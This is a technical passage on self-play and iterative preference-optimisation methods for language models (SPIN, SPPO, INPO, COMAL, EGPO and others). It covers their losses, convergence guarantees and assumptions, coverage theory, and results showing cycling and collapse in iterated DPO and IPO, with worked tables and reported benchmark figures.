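"Self-play" also refers to self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024. In SPIN, the chosen response is a human answer from a fine-tuning dataset, and the rejected response is the model's own answer to the same prompt. The method involves no judge and no circular preferences.

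Liao, Song and Lu, in *DRIFT*, set out the derivation. It starts with a function $f(x,y)$ that should be high for human answers and low for the model's. With $y$ a human answer and $y'$ a sample from the latest policy $\pi_t$, training minimises the average of $\ell\big(f(x,y) - f(x,y')\big)$, where $\ell(z) = -\log\sigma(z)$. The next policy should then score well on $f$ without moving far from $\pi_t$. This is the KL-regularised objective from the DPO derivation, with $f$ as the reward and $\pi_t$ as the reference model. As in that derivation, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_t)$ can take the place of $f$, which gives

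$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIN}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right)\right],$$

which is the DPO loss with a reference refresh in every round.

Training stops when the model matches the data. At that point $y$ and $y'$ come from the same distribution, so the gap inside the sigmoid averages zero for any $\pi_\theta$. Because $\ell$ is convex, the average loss can't be lower than $\ell(0) = \log 2$, and leaving the policy unchanged already achieves this value.

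The expected first step of each round also points in the same direction as supervised fine-tuning on the human answers. All pairs start with equal weight, and the gradient of the log-probability averages zero over a model's own samples, so the rejected responses contribute only noise. They begin to affect the expected step as the policy moves away from $\pi_t$ during the round.

SPIN needs no preference labels, but its target is the human answers, so the policy also learns habits from them that don't improve an answer. DRIFT reduces this problem by removing the longest common subsequence of the human and model answers before computing the loss. For "The meeting moved to Monday" and "The meeting moved to Tuesday", only the two days remain. DRIFT also adds a second term that rewards the model for giving each word of the human answer a high probability somewhere in its output. On summarisation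 with Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.1 8B, it did better than both SPIN and further fine-tuning, with gains of up to 16% on the SAMSum dialogue dataset.

### From win rates to the SPPO loss

In the game methods, the policy writes both responses and a judge compares them. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, start from multiplicative weights, a classic algorithm for two-player games. It raises the probability of each response according to its win rate against the current policy:

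$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_t(x)}\,\pi_t(y \mid x)\,e^{P(y \succ \pi_t)/\beta}.$$

This is the exact solution of the KL-regularised objective, with the win rate as the reward and $\pi_t$ as the reference model. Taking logarithms shows what each log-ratio should be after the update:

$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} = \frac{P(y \succ \pi_t)}{\beta} - \log Z_t(x).$$

DPO and IPO would now subtract the equations for two responses to remove $Z_t(x)$. SPPO instead keeps one equation per response and replaces $\log Z_t(x)$ with the constant $1/(2\beta)$. With $h_\theta(y)$ for the log-ratio against $\pi_t$, the loss is

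$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_t}\left[\left(h_\theta(y) - \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\hat P(y \succ \pi_t) - \frac12\right)\right)^2\right],$$

where $\hat P$ is the win rate estimated from a few samples. A response that wins more than half its comparisons should become more likely, and one that wins fewer should become less likely.

The constant is accurate if all win rates are close to one half relative to $\beta$. Wu and colleagues use a step size equivalent to $\beta = 0.001$, which can make the constant very inaccurate. Suppose half of the policy's responses have a win rate of 0.6 and half have 0.4. The exact update would give all the probability to the better half, doubling the likelihood of each of those responses, so their log-ratios should be 0.69, but the SPPO target is 100. No policy can multiply the likelihood of half its responses by $e^{100}$, so the loss determines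 the direction of training, and how far the policy moves depends on the learning rate and the number of steps.

SPPO was also meant to prevent likelihood displacement. For one pair with a unanimous label, let $u$ and $v$ be $\beta$ times the chosen and rejected log-ratios. In this notation, the losses are

$$\text{IPO: } (u - v - 1)^2, \qquad \text{SPPO: } \left(u - \tfrac12\right)^2 + \left(v + \tfrac12\right)^2.$$

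If $u = -0.5$ and $v = -1.5$, the IPO loss is zero even though both responses have become less likely, whereas SPPO pushes both likelihoods back up. SPPO's correction is weak at $\beta = 0.001$, because a log-ratio of −20 for the chosen response makes $u$ only −0.02, which strengthens the upward push by 4%.

### Other opponents, regularisers and losses

SPPO has no fixed reference model, so nothing holds the policy near its starting point over many rounds. Several related methods add one, which means that they need two settings. From here on, $\beta$ is the strength of the pull towards the fixed reference model and $\eta$ is the step size, so a larger $\eta$ lets the policy move further from its latest version. (SPPO's $\beta$ corresponds to $1/\eta$.)

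Nash-MD, from Munos and colleagues (2023), changes the opponent. The policy plays against a mixture of itself and the reference model,

$$\pi_t^{\text{mix}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)^{1-\eta\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\eta\beta},$$

and the update starts from this mixture too. Its normalising sum covers every possible response, so the practical version mixes the two models' probabilities one token at a time, which gives a somewhat different distribution.

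Direct Nash Optimization, from Rosset and colleagues (2024), keeps the latest policy as the opponent and compares responses in pairs. Its theoretical loss is a cross-entropy between the true difference in win rate and the difference that the log-ratios imply. But Wu and colleagues report that the practical version used the ordinary DPO loss, with GPT-4 as the judge and GPT-4's answers added to the data. Its results are therefore better evidence about iterative DPO with a strong judge than about the new loss.

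Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO), which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds the pull towards the reference model to an IPO-style loss. Let $s$ be the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, under the policy in training ($s_\theta$), the latest policy ($s_t$) and the reference model ($s_{\text{ref}}$). The loss for a pair is

$$\left(s_\theta - \eta\beta\,s_{\text{ref}} - (1-\eta\beta)\,s_t - \frac{\eta}{2}\right)^2.$$

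The target is a weighted average of the two older gaps, plus $\eta/2$. If there are two possible responses and the same one always wins, the gap settles at $1/(2\beta)$ above its reference value. IPO has the same limit with a fixed reference model but loses it when the reference is refreshed. INPO needs only one label per pair and no win-rate estimate, because the labels average out to the win rates over many pairs sampled from the latest policy.

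*RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) keeps SPPO's loss and opponent and adds a penalty $\lambda R(\pi_\theta, \pi_{\text{ref}})$. The distance $R$ can be the usual KL divergence, forward KL (the same divergence with its arguments swapped), or another measure.

| Method | Opponent | Distance from a fixed reference | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Latest policy | None | Squared error on each log-ratio |
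| Nash-MD | Mixture of latest policy and reference | KL | Policy gradient on the win rate |
| Direct Nash Optimization | Latest policy | None | Cross-entropy on pairs (DPO in practice) |
| INPO | Latest policy | KL | Squared error on the gap |
| RSPO | Latest policy | KL, forward KL or others | SPPO loss plus a penalty |

### Average and last-iterate convergence

Multiplicative weights do not converge in the circular example. Near the equilibrium, one exact update multiplies the policy's distance from it by about $\sqrt{1 + 0.03/\beta^2}$, where $\beta$ is again the strength of the pull towards the latest policy. This factor is above 1 for every $\beta$, so the policy always spirals outwards, but it does so more slowly as $\beta$ grows. The factor is 2 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 1.015 at $\beta = 1$.

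The table compares this with a second procedure, in which each row is the exact equilibrium of a game with a KL penalty of strength 0.1 for diverging from the policy in the row above. Each policy is a list of the probabilities of A, B and C.

| Round | Multiplicative weights, $\beta = 0.1$ | Best opponent wins | Penalised game, moving reference | Best opponent wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 56% | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 56% |
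| 1 | 0.58, 0.11, 0.31 | 64% | 0.41, 0.25, 0.34 | 55% |
| 2 | 0.19, 0.03, 0.79 | 68% | 0.33, 0.30, 0.38 | 51% |
| 3 | 0.01, 0.12, 0.87 | 76% | 0.31, 0.34, 0.35 | 51% |
| 4 | 0.00, 0.71, 0.29 | 62% | 0.32, 0.34, 0.33 | 50% |

With multiplicative weights, the most likely response changes from A to C to B, and after three rounds the policy is easier to beat than at the start. But if the steps are small enough, the average of the policies over many rounds approaches a probability of one third for each response. Researchers call this average-iterate convergence. Last-iterate convergence is the stronger property that the final policy approaches the equilibrium.

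The distinction matters because developers deploy the final policy. To use the average, they would have to keep the model from every round and pick one at random for each prompt. Merging the models' parameters isn't equivalent, because it roughly averages their log-probabilities, not their probabilities. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024) write in *COMAL* that they know of no one who has deployed such an average.

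A fixed reference model stops the spiral but moves the point at which training settles. In the example, training settles at the first row of the penalised game, and a policy that always answers C beats the resulting policy 55% of the time. Moving the reference to each new equilibrium brings the policy towards one third, but each row takes many updates. Even with the best step size, it takes about 16 updates to cut the error within one penalised game to a tenth.

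Liu and colleagues ran the practical algorithms on a similar circle of preferences, with win probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. Iterative DPO jumped between policies that each gave a single response almost every time. Iterative IPO and SPPO cycled, and INPO settled away from the equilibrium. Only COMAL, which moves the reference as in the table, reached the equilibrium.

### What the guarantees assume

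For SPPO, Wu and colleagues prove that the duality gap of the average policy shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, so halving the gap takes four times as many rounds. The proof assumes exact minimisation with the true $\log Z_t$, which SPPO replaces with a constant in practice. It also requires $1/\beta$ to shrink as $1/\sqrt{T}$, whereas the experiments set $1/\beta$ to 1,000 for three rounds.

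COMAL and Magnetic Preference Optimization (MPO; Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) both provably achieve last-iterate convergence by moving the reference. COMAL uses INPO to solve each penalised game. MPO uses policy gradients and replaces the opponent and the reference together after a fixed number of updates. In both, the distance to the penalised equilibrium shrinks exponentially if the updates are exact and the steps are small enough. The sequence of penalised equilibria then converges to the equilibrium of the original game, but neither paper gives a rate for this convergence. MPO also needs enough updates between reference changes to come close to each penalised equilibrium.

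COMAL's theorem assumes that some equilibrium policy gives positive probability to every response that the initial model can produce. This holds in the circular example, but it is hard to believe for a language model, which gives some probability to every string of tokens, including gibberish. Any response that an equilibrium policy uses must win exactly half its comparisons against that policy, so the assumption implies that gibberish does too.

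*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) counteracts the spiral by making a provisional update, measuring win rates against the provisional policy, and then using those win rates to update the original policy. In the circular example with a step size of 1 and no fixed reference, an ordinary update near the equilibrium increases the distance to it by 1.5%, while an EGPO update reduces that distance by 1.5%.

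With a fixed reference, Zhou and colleagues prove that the distance to the penalised equilibrium shrinks by a factor of $1-\eta\beta$ per update. Random errors in the win rates leave a remaining error proportional to their variance but do not slow the convergence. With a uniform reference and a small enough $\beta$, the final policy also reaches any chosen duality gap in the original game, after a number of updates roughly inversely proportional to that gap. These are the most complete guarantees of the group, but the analysis gives each response its own parameter and requires

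$$\eta \le \frac{1}{\beta + 2|\mathcal{Y}| + 1},$$

where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of possible responses. With only 1,000 responses and $\beta = 0.1$, reducing the bound tenfold takes about 46,000 updates. For a language model the theorem gives no useful number.

Tang and colleagues prove that RSPO's last iterate converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game if the samples stay on-policy and the penalty is sufficiently convex. They suggest that forward KL breaks the convexity condition, but their best Mistral model was trained with a penalty that includes it.

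### Finding responses the policy rarely writes

Most of these theorems assume the win rates are known. In training, the policy learns them only for responses it samples, and a very good response that the initial model almost never writes may never be sampled.

In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that INPO can fail because it explores too little. They construct a game in which, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy stays a constant distance from the equilibrium until the total number of samples exceeds about $\delta e^{1/(4\beta)}/4$. For $\beta = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.1$, that is 1.8 billion samples. This is a worst case, but it shows that sampling from a changing policy does not guarantee adequate exploration.

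Their remedy, ENPO, adds a term to the loss that rewards the likelihood of the policy's own recent samples, which keeps each update close to the previous policy. It also uses a separate explorer policy to write one response in each pair. ENPO chooses the explorer to produce responses on which the new policy and some plausible alternative differ most, relative to how well the existing pairs already constrain that difference. The total shortfall over $T$ rounds then grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, without the exponential dependence on $1/\beta$.

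The guarantee applies to the best policy found or to a mixture of all of them, not to the last one. It assumes a finite set of policies that contains nearly every exact update and has bounded log-ratios between its members. The number of comparisons grows as the cube of the round number, reaching about a million in round 100. For language models, Nan and colleagues use a simplified version, DENPO, that replaces the search for an explorer with an approximation that needs less computation.

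### Results on language models

Wu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct for three rounds of about 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts each. The policy wrote five responses to every prompt, PairRM compared them all, and training used the responses with the highest and lowest average scores. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the starting model scored 17.1%.

| Loss | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Characters per answer, round 3 |
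|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 23.8% | 24.2% | 22.3% | 2,189 |
| IPO | 23.8% | 21.1% | 20.1% | 2,760 |
| SPPO | 24.8% | 26.9% | 28.5% | 2,163 |

SPPO kept improving while the other two declined. On school mathematics, accuracy fell from 41.9% to 32.3% under DPO but was 42.7% after three rounds of SPPO. The gains elsewhere were smaller. SPPO's MT-Bench score was below the starting model's 7.51 in the first two rounds and ended barely above it, at 7.59.

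More rounds do not help SPPO much. When Tang and colleagues ran it for nine rounds, the best model came from the third round and scored 29.2%. With the same judge, RSPO reached 35.4% in three rounds using both KL and forward KL. For Llama 3 8B, adding KL alone raised the score from 38.8% to 43.7%. Regularisation also made the Mistral model's answers more varied. KL divergence in this direction can preserve variety that the reference model already has, although it usually favours a few common answers.

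COMAL's experiment is the longest. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B for up to 42 rounds of about 10,000 prompts, using the pairwise model Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B as the judge for both training and evaluation. Iterative IPO improved fastest at first but fell behind after six rounds as its answers quickly grew longer. INPO began to decline after about 30 rounds, while COMAL improved until about the 36th. COMAL's best checkpoint beat the best iterative IPO checkpoint 55.9% of the time and the best INPO checkpoint 51.3% of the time, though the second result is well within chance on 805 prompts. COMAL's advantage was clearer at the end of training, when the other methods had deteriorated. COMAL also used a smaller step size after it changed the reference, which probably contributed to its stability.

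Wang and colleagues tested MPO on safety with Gemma-2B and a preference model they trained from the same base. With GPT-4o as the judge, MPO's answers beat those of the fine-tuned starting model 51.8%, 69.9% and 79.5% of the time after rounds one, two and three. A model trained on the same number of prompts without self-play won only 30.1% of the time, and most of its other comparisons were ties. The researchers conclude that a policy can overfit to a fixed opponent. Keeping the reference fixed also did worse in a separate test, so part of the gain may come from letting the policy move further. Four rounds raised a Llama 3 8B model's average on general benchmarks only from 33.2% to 34.0%.

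Zhou and colleagues used EGPO to train Gemma-2-2B on safety prompts for up to ten epochs, with a second Gemma-2-2B as the judge throughout. The best EGPO checkpoint beat the starting model 77.4% of the time, compared with 72.9% for Nash-MD and 71.9% for MPO. EGPO won 53–56% of direct comparisons against Nash-MD and 51–53% against MPO. However, each EGPO update uses two steps, so the same number of epochs may not take the same amount of compute.

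Nan and colleagues compared INPO with DENPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct over three rounds of 20,000 prompts, repeating each run three times. The judge was Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rates judged by GPT-4 Turbo, with standard deviations.

| Step size, relative to default | INPO | DENPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.8% ± 0.5 | 44.3% ± 0.8 |
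| 2 | 44.2% ± 1.8 | 45.5% ± 0.9 |
| 4 | 39.6% ± 1.8 | 47.5% ± 2.1 |
| 8 | 26.8% ± 1.6 | 47.9% ± 1.5 |

The starting model scored 28.6%, so training with INPO at the largest step made the model worse. DENPO tolerates large steps much better. With each method at its best setting, DENPO leads by only 2.1 points, and with three runs, part of that could be chance.

### Is it the game or the tuning?

A better judge does not explain the gains over iterative DPO, because Wu and colleagues ran DPO, IPO and SPPO with the same starting model, prompts, judge and rule for choosing pairs. More careful tuning is also a less likely explanation, because they tuned each method by the same criterion, its win rate according to PairRM on held-out prompts.

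Differences in tuning still complicate the comparison. The company Snorkel had earlier run three rounds of iterative DPO with the same starting model, prompts and judge, and its published model scores 26.4% on AlpacaEval 2. Against that model, SPPO's lead shrinks from 6.2 points to 2.1. On MT-Bench the two are practically equal, at 7.59 and 7.58. AIPO and SimPO, which do not use the game framework, score higher than SPPO on Mistral (32.1% for SimPO).

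The game defines success as winning according to the training judge, PairRM, and IPO beat SPPO when PairRM judged the final models. Wu and colleagues attribute this to IPO's models exploiting PairRM's bias toward long answers. That explanation is plausible, and it makes SPPO's AlpacaEval result more impressive as a sign that SPPO avoided the judge's errors, but the result is not evidence that SPPO came closer to the equilibrium.

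A better judge can also improve results as much as a better loss can. Tang and colleagues found that RSPO with PairRM, which has 0.4 billion parameters, did about as well on Llama 3 8B as SPPO with an 8-billion-parameter judge. Results from papers that use different judges are therefore weak evidence about which loss is better.

There is little evidence that circular preferences explain any of these gains. Zhou and colleagues call their results non-transitive because MPO beat Nash-MD directly but did slightly worse than Nash-MD against the starting model. But these results are consistent with a single ranking of MPO first, Nash-MD second and the starting model last. Nan and colleagues used a reward model as the judge, which gives each response one score and so cannot have circular preferences. INPO still scored 45.8% in their experiment, compared with 40.8% for XPO, a variant of DPO with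 added exploration. Its advantage must have come from something else, such as the squared loss or the regularisation.

Wu and colleagues' ablation supports this reading. Estimating each win rate from two responses gave 28.3%, compared with 28.5% from five, so an accurate estimate of how a response fares against the whole policy hardly mattered. Checking for circles directly would take little extra computation, since SPPO already has the judge compare all five responses to each prompt. A developer could count how many of the ten groups of three form a circle before choosing a method designed to handle circles.

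## Checking whether repeated rounds settle, cycle or collapse

Repeated rounds of DPO or IPO settle if every round has the same target policy and each batch of pairs is large enough to bring the model closer to it. If the target changes whenever the model changes, training can cycle between policies or collapse onto a single response. Two papers from early 2026 reach different but compatible results, because they make very different assumptions. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves that on-policy DPO converges exponentially fast in the number of rounds. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that iterated IPO can oscillate indefinitely or lose all its variety.

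### Coverage

Coverage is how well the sampled responses represent the differences that matter to the optimal policy. Suppose responses differ only in whether they include a worked example, and the optimal policy includes one half the time. If the current policy includes one 1% of the time, only about 2% of random pairs contain one response with an example and one without. The labels on the other 98% give no information about how much the judge values examples. Sampling from the optimal policy would make half the pairs informative, about 25 times as many.

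The coverage coefficient $C$ generalises this factor of 25 to many features. It is the largest ratio, over all directions in feature space, of the variance among the optimal policy's responses to the variance among the current policy's. A high coefficient therefore means poor coverage. The analysis of sharpening uses a different coverage coefficient, although both become large when useful responses are rare.

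Raheja and Pochhi describe a related earlier result, which they credit to Song and colleagues. Methods that learn from a fixed dataset need data that covers every candidate policy, whereas online reinforcement learning needs data that covers only the best one.

### Why each round improves the next

Kim and colleagues analyse policies of the form

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)},$$

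where $\phi$ is a fixed list of $d$ features and training adjusts only their weights $\theta$. In each round, the current policy writes $n$ new pairs, the judge labels them, and DPO finds the weights that fit that batch best. Let $r_k$ be the distance between the weights and their optimal values after $k$ rounds. With high probability,

$$r_{k+1}^2 \le \frac{A}{n}\,C(r_k),$$

where $C(r)$ is the worst coverage coefficient of any policy within distance $r$ of the optimum, and $A$ collects the constants and a logarithmic factor. A closer policy writes more informative pairs, and those pairs bring the next policy closer still.

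In the worked-example case, the single weight sets the log-odds of including an example. The table gives values for when the bound holds with equality and $A/n$ is 0.1.

| Round | Distance before | Samples with an example | Coverage coefficient | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 1% | 25.3 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 17% | 1.8 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 40% | 1.05 | 0.32 |

More rounds would barely help after this because the coefficient cannot fall below 1. Only a larger batch would reduce the remaining error. If a learner kept sampling from the initial policy, its coefficient would stay at 25.3. It would reach a distance of 0.92 with the same three batches and would need about 24 batches to reach 0.32.

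The first batch has to be large enough for the first round to lower the bound on the error. If the batches were a ninth of the size, the bound after one round would be 4.8, which is larger than the starting distance. The theorem therefore requires $n$ to exceed a multiple of $C(R)$, where $R$ is the largest distance allowed between the optimal and initial weights. Above that threshold, the error shrinks by a constant factor per round until it reaches a floor of roughly $R/\sqrt{n}$.

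### How many samples this saves

Any method restricted to pairs from the initial policy needs, in the worst case, at least on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ pairs to bring the weights within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. Kim and colleagues summarise the on-policy requirement as about $C\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ and call the difference an exponential separation. Their full result gives a smaller gap, because the on-policy total is the larger of $C\ln(R/\varepsilon)$ and $R^2/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors. The table gives these totals for $R = 10$ and $C = 10{,}000$, leaving out all constants.

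| Target error $\varepsilon$ | Initial policy only | On-policy rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 23,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 46,000 |
| 0.01 | 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.001 | 10,000,000,000 | 100,000,000 |

The rounds don't reduce the total if a rough answer is enough. When the answer must be very precise, both totals grow as $1/\varepsilon^2$, and the rounds reduce the total by a constant factor of $C/R^2$, here 100. This factor can be very large because $C$ can grow exponentially with $R$.

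The lower bound also depends on where the fixed dataset comes from. If the pairs come from another model, that model's coverage replaces that of the initial policy, so a well-chosen dataset can be much better than the table suggests. Kim and colleagues use this to design a hybrid method, which draws half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, computed before training, that spreads the samples over all the feature directions. Two rounds are then enough, and the number of pairs no longer depends on $C$. Computing that distribution means solving an optimisation problem over all possible responses to every prompt, which is infeasible for a language model, and their experiments do not include it.

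If $C$ grows fast enough with distance, the best schedule starts with a large batch, when coverage is poor, then uses smaller ones, and ends with a large batch for precision.

### What the convergence proof assumes

The proof assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, an optimal policy in the linear family above, and a judge that draws each label with exactly the right probability. If the judge is biased, the policy still converges, but to the judge's preferences. Real networks change their features during training, and this setting does not model the interference between responses that causes likelihood displacement in them.

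The reference model must also stay fixed, so that every round has the same target policy. Kim and colleagues advise against refreshing it, because each exactly solved round with a refresh weakens the regularisation further (the $\beta/T$ rule).

The theorem's constants are too large for it to be useful in choosing a batch size. With ten features, $R = 10$, $\beta = 0.1$ and a 5% chance of failure, its condition requires about 25 million pairs per round even when coverage is perfect. The reason for the improvement, that better policies generate more informative pairs, still applies in practice.

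### Tests of on-policy DPO

Kim and colleagues first trained a small Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, with a larger Pythia reward model as the judge. They compared five on-policy rounds with five passes over the pairs from the first round, and repeated each run five times. The on-policy model improved throughout, while the other stopped improving early and got worse after the first pass.

Training Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts with three passes of offline DPO raised its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 32.0% to 41.3%. The table shows the on-policy results. REBEL fits differences in reward directly and refreshes the reference model every round. The calibrated version subtracts from each reward a multiple of the log-ratio the policy has already accumulated relative to the original model. If that multiple equals $\beta$, the subtraction exactly cancels the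 effect of refreshing the reference.

| Round | DPO, fixed reference | REBEL | Calibrated REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.8% | 40.8% | 39.0% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 43.0% | 42.2% |
| 3 | 45.4% | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| 4 | – | 43.6% | 43.9% |
| 5 | – | 42.9% | 44.1% |

These results are good evidence that fresh pairs help, but weak evidence for the convergence rate. Three rounds of DPO, with gains of 7.9, 3.3 and 2.3 points, are too few to distinguish exponential convergence from ordinary diminishing returns. The on-policy summarisation model also received five times as many labelled pairs as its offline counterpart, so comparing the two does not test whether on-policy training needs fewer samples. REBEL's decline after the third round is consistent with the warning about refreshing, but it is less than a point, and $\beta$ also changed during the run.

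### When the target follows the policy

Chen and colleagues remove the sampling error by assuming unlimited labels, and allow any pattern of preferences. In their setup, each round finds the exact IPO optimum, which then influences the next round. Two settings control this influence. The setting $\alpha$ is how far the reference follows the policy, from 0 for a fixed reference to 1 for a full refresh. The setting $\lambda$ is the share of samples drawn from the current policy; the rest come from a fixed source $\pi_0$.

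Their $\beta$ is the inverse of the regularisation strength. In the convention used here, the update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1-\alpha}\,e^{P(y \succ \mu_t)/\beta}, \qquad \mu_t = \lambda\pi_t + (1-\lambda)\pi_0,$$

where $P(y \succ \mu_t)$ is the win rate of response $y$ against the mixture of samples. With $\alpha = \lambda = 1$, this is the multiplicative-weights update behind SPPO.

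The sampling distribution matters here because it determines which opponents each response is compared with. Suppose response A beats both B and C 51% of the time, and B beats C 99% of the time. If 90% of the samples are C and the rest are split evenly between A and B, A's win rate is 51% and B's is 94%. With a reference model that gives all three equal probability, IPO then makes B the most likely response even though A beats it. Chen and colleagues prove that under any fixed sampling distribution, IPO can fail to rank first a response that beats all the others. DPO has a similar weakness, since its optimum depends on the sampling distribution unless preferences follow Bradley–Terry exactly.

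For a set of $K$ responses, let $M$ be the matrix of preference probabilities with one half subtracted from each entry, and let $\|M\|$ be its largest singular value, which measures how strong the preferences are overall. Chen and colleagues prove that the policy converges to a single limit from any starting point if

$$\alpha + \frac{\lambda}{2\beta}\,\|M\| < 1.$$

This condition is sufficient but very demanding. If the preferences are unknown, one has to use the upper bound $\|M\| \le (K-1)/2$. With this bound, the condition fails even for two responses when $\beta = 0.1$, the reference is fixed and all samples are on-policy.

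### The circular case

The condition for oscillation comes from the circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability $\tfrac12 + a$. With a uniform reference and a uniform fixed source, the equilibrium gives each response a probability of one third. Near it, one update rotates the policy around the equilibrium and multiplies its distance by

$$\sqrt{\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2}}.$$

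If this factor is above 1, the policy moves away and keeps oscillating. As with multiplicative weights, a full refresh puts the factor above 1 for every $\beta$, as long as some of the samples are on-policy.

The circular example of the previous section has $a = 0.3$, so $\|M\|$ is $\sqrt3\,a$, or 0.52. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the theorem guarantees convergence when $\lambda/\beta$ ($\beta\lambda$ in the paper's notation) is below about 1.92, and the equilibrium is unstable when $\lambda/\beta$ is above 5. If all samples are on-policy, convergence is guaranteed for $\beta$ above 0.52 and the equilibrium is unstable for $\beta$ below 0.2. Between these two values the factor is below 1, so a policy that starts close to the equilibrium returns to it, but neither result establishes what happens to a policy that starts further away.

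The table shows how the probabilities of A, B and C change for one value in the unstable range and one in the undecided range, with all samples on-policy.

| Round | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.48, 0.11, 0.41 | 0.45, 0.23, 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.11, 0.11, 0.78 | 0.36, 0.24, 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.01, 0.72, 0.27 | 0.29, 0.30, 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.19, 0.78, 0.03 | 0.28, 0.35, 0.37 |
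| 5 | 0.88, 0.11, 0.01 | 0.30, 0.37, 0.33 |

At $\beta = 0.3$, the policy spirals towards a probability of one third for each of A, B and C from this starting point, although this is not guaranteed. At $\beta = 0.1$, the most probable option changes from A to C to B and back to A.

DPO can be unstable at values of $\beta$ where IPO is stable. The sigmoid has a slope of one quarter near a 50% win rate, so a 51% win rate corresponds to a DPO score difference of about 0.04. This makes DPO's updates about four times as large as IPO's at the same $\beta$. In this example, the equilibrium becomes unstable when $\lambda/\beta$ reaches 1.25 for DPO, compared with 5 for IPO, so fully on-policy DPO needs a $\beta$ above 0.8.

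### Collapse under consistent preferences

Collapse, unlike cycling, happens with ordinary preferences. Chen and colleagues assume that preferences are strongly transitive, which means that responses can be ranked and that the preference for one response over another gets no weaker as they get further apart in the ranking. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, A must beat C at least 80% of the time. Bradley–Terry preferences always satisfy this assumption. The theorem also requires each response to beat at least one opponent strictly more often than the next response in the ranking does.

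A higher-ranked response then has a higher win rate than a lower-ranked one against any mixture of samples that includes every response. Each update adds the difference in their win rates, divided by $\beta$, to the log-odds between them. With $\alpha = 1$, nothing removes what earlier rounds added, so the log-odds grow without limit and the probability of the top response approaches 1. From some round onwards, the policy's entropy falls with each update.

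Suppose there are only two responses, A beats B 73% of the time, and the reference model gives them equal probability. Their win rates differ by 0.23 whatever the sample mix. At $\beta = 0.1$, each round adds 2.3 to the log-odds of A, so with full refreshes A's probability is 0.91 after one round, 0.990 after two and 0.999 after three. If A won only 51% of the time, it would still reach a probability of 0.99 after 46 rounds. As with log-probability rewards, the top response need not be a good one, since the ranking comes from the judge.

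When $\alpha$ is below 1, each round keeps only a share $\alpha$ of the log-odds built up relative to the original reference. The total then levels off at $1/(1-\alpha)$ times the contribution of one round. If the difference in reward or win rate stays constant, as it does here, training therefore converges to the policy that a fixed reference would give with a regularisation strength of

$$\beta(1-\alpha).$$

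With $\alpha = 0.5$, A's probability settles at 0.990 instead of 0.91. Doubling $\beta$ to 0.2 brings it back to 0.91.

For more responses, the theorem states that the top response eventually has a probability of at least

$$1 - \left(\exp\left[\frac{\lambda\delta}{2\beta(1-\alpha)}\right] - 1\right)^{-1},$$

where $\delta$ is the smallest difference in win rate between neighbours in the ranking, counting only opponents from the fixed source. This bound can be very loose. In the two-response example with $\alpha = \lambda = 0.5$, it is negative, although the true limit is 0.990.

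The bound also gives little support to the paper's claim that more on-policy sampling increases collapse. Because $\delta$ is proportional to $1-\lambda$, the exponent contains $\lambda(1-\lambda)$, which is largest at $\lambda = 0.5$ and zero for fully on-policy sampling. A separate theorem about single rounds supports the claim better. If two strong responses have rewards that differ by 1, their win rates differ by 0.23 when the opponent is one of the two, but by only about 0.01 when the opponent is a much worse response, because both nearly always beat it. Sampling more of the strong responses therefore widens the gap between their win rates.

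### Simulations with HelpSteer scores

Chen and colleagues tested the predictions on preferences derived from HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset in which people scored responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They used 7,497 prompts with four responses each. For every pair of responses, they picked one of the five attributes at random and applied the sigmoid to the difference in scores to get a preference probability. Of the resulting matrices, 118 were cyclic and 4,924 were strongly transitive, and they excluded the rest.

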